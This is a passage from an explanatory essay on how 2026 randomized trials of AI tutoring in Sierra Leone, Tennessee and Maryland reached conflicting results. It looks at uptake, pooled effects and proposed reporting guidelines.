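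Both findings are correlations. A firm that already planned to cut staff may have adopted AI in several departments for that reason. Only 2% of firms made AI-related cuts. By contrast, a firm's commercial performance rises with all three measures, so the choice of measure matters much less for that outcome.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Researchers who run a trial can choose the tool and decide who gets it, so they should be able to describe the treatment more exactly than survey researchers can. Three trials published in 2026 tested "AI tutoring". One found a clear gain, one a small gain and one a loss. They measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

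Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the 48 mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot meant to lead students to an answer. For eight weeks, pupils in these classes worked in pairs on a shared device in half of their lessons. Teachers wrote the starting questions and led a class discussion afterwards. About three-quarters of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions, and only 2% gave solutions. Pupils in these classes gained 0.258 SD more on an independent mathematics test than those in ordinary lessons.

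Google updated Gemini during the trial, so pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. The researchers accepted this because schools would also use the latest version. They tested pupils only before and after the trial, so the result averages the effects of the two models, and nobody can separate them.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, during their daily remedial sessions. They could also use its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and questions but not answers. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

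Oreopoulos and Low found that the pupils rarely used the tutor. Although 96% of them wrote to it at least once, the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days. The median pupil asked for help 17% of the time when they made a mistake in an exercise session. The gains were about what earlier studies would predict for Khan Academy without AI, so the exercises alone may have produced them. The treatment also changed in January 2026, near the end of the trial, when Khan Academy made the tutor open by itself.

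The third trial took place at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add a study assistant to their course websites. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials that the instructor selected. Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower than those without it. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29 SD, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

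| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | assistant based on GPT-4o |
| Students | 1,763 in junior secondary school | middle-school pupils behind in mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates |
| How they used it | in pairs, in lessons that teachers planned | alone, in daily remedial sessions, asking the tutor if they wished | alone, whenever they wished |
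| Uptake | 69% reached the planned 12 hours | the median pupil wrote to the tutor on a third of practice days | about 15% ever used it |
| Comparison group | ordinary mathematics lessons | usual remedial lessons, some with other software | the same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Outcome | independent mathematics test | district's mathematics test | final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD in the same course, −0.29 SD overall |

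### A tutor that few students used

The Maryland result is hard to explain as an effect of the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and that about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, then

effect of access = share who used it × effect on users

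−0.29 = 0.15 × (−1.9).

Each user would have had to lose about 1.9 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. A study assistant that many of its users opened only once is very unlikely to have caused such a drop. Students with access also took part less in online course activities, by 0.90 SD. By the same arithmetic, each user would have had to reduce their participation by 6 SD.

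The loss must therefore have come mostly from something other than students' use of the assistant. Instructors who had it may have taught differently, for example by setting fewer online activities. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance, since there were only 30 instructors and they grade differently. Either explanation would make the result a poor guide to how AI tutors affect students.

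Bartanen also objects to the word "tutor". The assistant had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but by default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode on. Liu and colleagues found that students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests, for practice or test preparation in 11%, and for comments on their own work in under 1%. If tutoring requires guiding students, most of the courses in the trial did not have an AI tutor. The published version is nevertheless called *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. Bartanen says Liu and colleagues do caution that their findings apply to the assistant as they configured it, not to AI tutoring that gives students more guidance.

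### What a pooled effect would mean

Using the larger Tennessee figure, the average of the three effects is

(0.26 + 0.08 − 0.37) / 3 = −0.01.

A reader could wrongly conclude from the average that AI tutoring does nothing, though none of the three trials found an effect of zero. The average also would not help a school decide whether to buy any of the three tools. It becomes +0.02 if a reviewer uses the university's overall figure of −0.29 instead of −0.37, so even its sign depends on which estimate the reviewer takes from a single trial.

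Liu also took part in a study of Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor, available to about 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, though they may have been keener on mathematics. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Liu wanted the Arizona and Maryland studies to appear together to show that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad". That conclusion is fair but not very informative, because it would be true of nearly any category this mixed.

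More careful reviewers combine many trials and allow for differences between them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pooled 14 studies and found that access to AI raised learning by 0.19 SD on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. It used a random-effects model, which assumes that each study has a true effect of its own:

effect in study i = μ + uᵢ

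Here μ is the average over all such studies, and uᵢ is how far study i is from that average. The interval from 0.08 to 0.29 applies only to μ. Adding studies narrows that interval but does not reduce the differences between the studies.

Those differences matter to a school because it will get one programme, not the average of all of them. If each of the 14 studies was about as precise as the one in Sierra Leone, then by a rough calculation the true effect of another programme of this kind would probably lie between −0.15 and +0.5 SD. That range includes the results from Tennessee and Sierra Leone, but also effects that would harm students.

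The term "AI tutoring" also covers quite different arrangements in these studies. Oreopoulos and Low describe an AI tutor that pupils in Ghana used through WhatsApp and that raised their scores by about 0.36 SD. In a British trial, AI drafted messages that a human tutor checked before sending, and the pupils believed they were writing to a person. Another study gave human tutors suggestions from a language model, so a person still taught the pupils.

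Narrower labels can be just as ambiguous. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a trial with 334 students in which some had unrestricted access to an AI tutor and others had to read by themselves first. Students with unrestricted access did 0.21 SD better than those with restricted access, nearly as large a difference as the tutor's average benefit of 0.23 SD. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier study of high-school students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 lowered later exam results, while a restricted version avoided this harm. The two studies used "restricted" to mean different things, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other. In the earlier study, the restricted AI offered guidance like a tutor's, while Fischer and colleagues restricted when students could use the AI.

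The trials available for pooling are also limited. Oreopoulos and Low describe the experimental evidence on language-model tutors as small, short-term and mostly from outside ordinary public schools. Reviewers could at least sort the trials by what students did with the AI, which would separate Sierra Leone's guided lessons from a chatbot that writes essays, even if both ran on the same model.

### Trials that describe their tools

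Some trials study several AI tools without treating them as one. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. It defined each AI tutor by its model and reasoning setting, gave every tutor the same two kinds of instructions, and assigned students among them at random, so readers can find out which tutor a student had. The trial found that AI and human tutoring were equivalent, but it counted any difference smaller than 0.25 SD as equivalent. That margin is nearly as large as the gain in Sierra Leone, although *StudentBench* measured it in standard deviations of students' gains, not of their scores.

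In the same Tennessee district, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils on a single mathematics platform to receive either AI help or the platform's ordinary help. A difference between the groups therefore comes from the AI and not from the exercises, whereas the Khanmigo trial could not separate the two effects.

A broad treatment can also be a reasonable choice. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own AI tools for their courses. Scores on exams where students could not use AI, mostly supervised and handwritten, rose by 0.32 SD (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). This average effect is what a university needs when deciding whether to help its instructors build such tools, but it is little help to an instructor deciding which tool to build.

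### What the 2026 guidelines ask for

The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* set out 33 requirements, several of which concern the definition of the treatment. They ask researchers to:

- name the AI tool, the population and the comparison in the title, and avoid vague phrases such as "we examine AI's effects";
- keep the model version fixed during the study, and check whether any change affected the results;
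- record how much each participant actually used the tool, and whether people in the comparison group used AI anyway;
- give both groups the same interface, with the AI switched off for the comparison group;
- write down before the trial how the AI is supposed to produce its effect.

They also offer a template for stating a result, which for Sierra Leone would read roughly as follows. Among pupils in 48 junior secondary mathematics classes, assignment to teacher-led lessons with Gemini's Guided Learning raised mathematics scores by an estimated 0.258 SD (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488) over eight weeks, compared with ordinary lessons. Any claim about other tools, countries or ages needs further evidence. Unlike "AI improves learning", this statement lets a school in another country see how its own situation differs.

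None of the three tutoring trials meets all of these requirements. The tools changed during the trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee, and the Tennessee trial compared a whole programme with ordinary remedial lessons, which sometimes used other software. Google and Fab AI have a fair reason for letting the model change, because schools cannot keep an old version of Gemini. Also testing pupils just before the update would have shown how much they gained with each model while keeping the trial realistic.

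The guidelines also call for a strict p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. Below this threshold, a result at least as far from zero as the one observed would occur less than once in 200 trials if there were no effect. The p-values are 0.029 for the Sierra Leone result and 0.019 for the student-level result from the 19 universities, so under the guidelines both would count as suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

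The guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They include a warning to institutions not to treat them as a finished standard. Following them in full would also be expensive because a trial large enough to show how effects differ between groups of people needs about four times as many participants.

### How much the definitions explain

Definitions explain much of the disagreement among the surveys. The Census Bureau raised its measure of AI use from 10% to 17% by changing a phrase. Weighting by employment, which is also a choice about what to count, raised it to 32%. It is uncertain how much of the remaining gap with the executives' 78% comes from wording, because the two surveys also asked different people.

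Definitions explain less of the disagreement between the tutoring trials. Calculations based on uptake suggest that the Maryland loss had little to do with how the assistant answered questions. Limiting "AI tutoring" to tools that guide students towards an answer would exclude most of the Maryland courses, and the other two trials would both show gains, but this would not explain the loss.

The difference between the Sierra Leone and Tennessee results could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD and includes the Tennessee result of 0.06 to 0.08. If the difference is real, it could have causes unrelated to the definition of AI. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so an extra source of explanations may have helped more there. The comparison pupils in Tennessee often had other mathematics software. The Sierra Leone trial also included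 pupils of all levels, while the Tennessee trial took those who were behind.

The last point may matter a good deal, because Gemini helped stronger pupils more. For each SD by which a pupil started above the average, the gain was 0.195 SD larger. If the same pattern held for weak pupils, then those who started 1 SD below the average would have gained only

0.258 − 0.195 = 0.063 SD,

which is close to the Tennessee result. This is a rough comparison between different countries, tests and tools, but it shows that the same tool could produce either result depending on who used it.

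Even with a precise name for the tool, the trials would therefore still have disagreed, but readers would not have treated them as three answers to one question. Researchers could then test the other explanations directly, for instance by giving weaker pupils in Sierra Leone and Tennessee the same tutor and the same kind of lesson.
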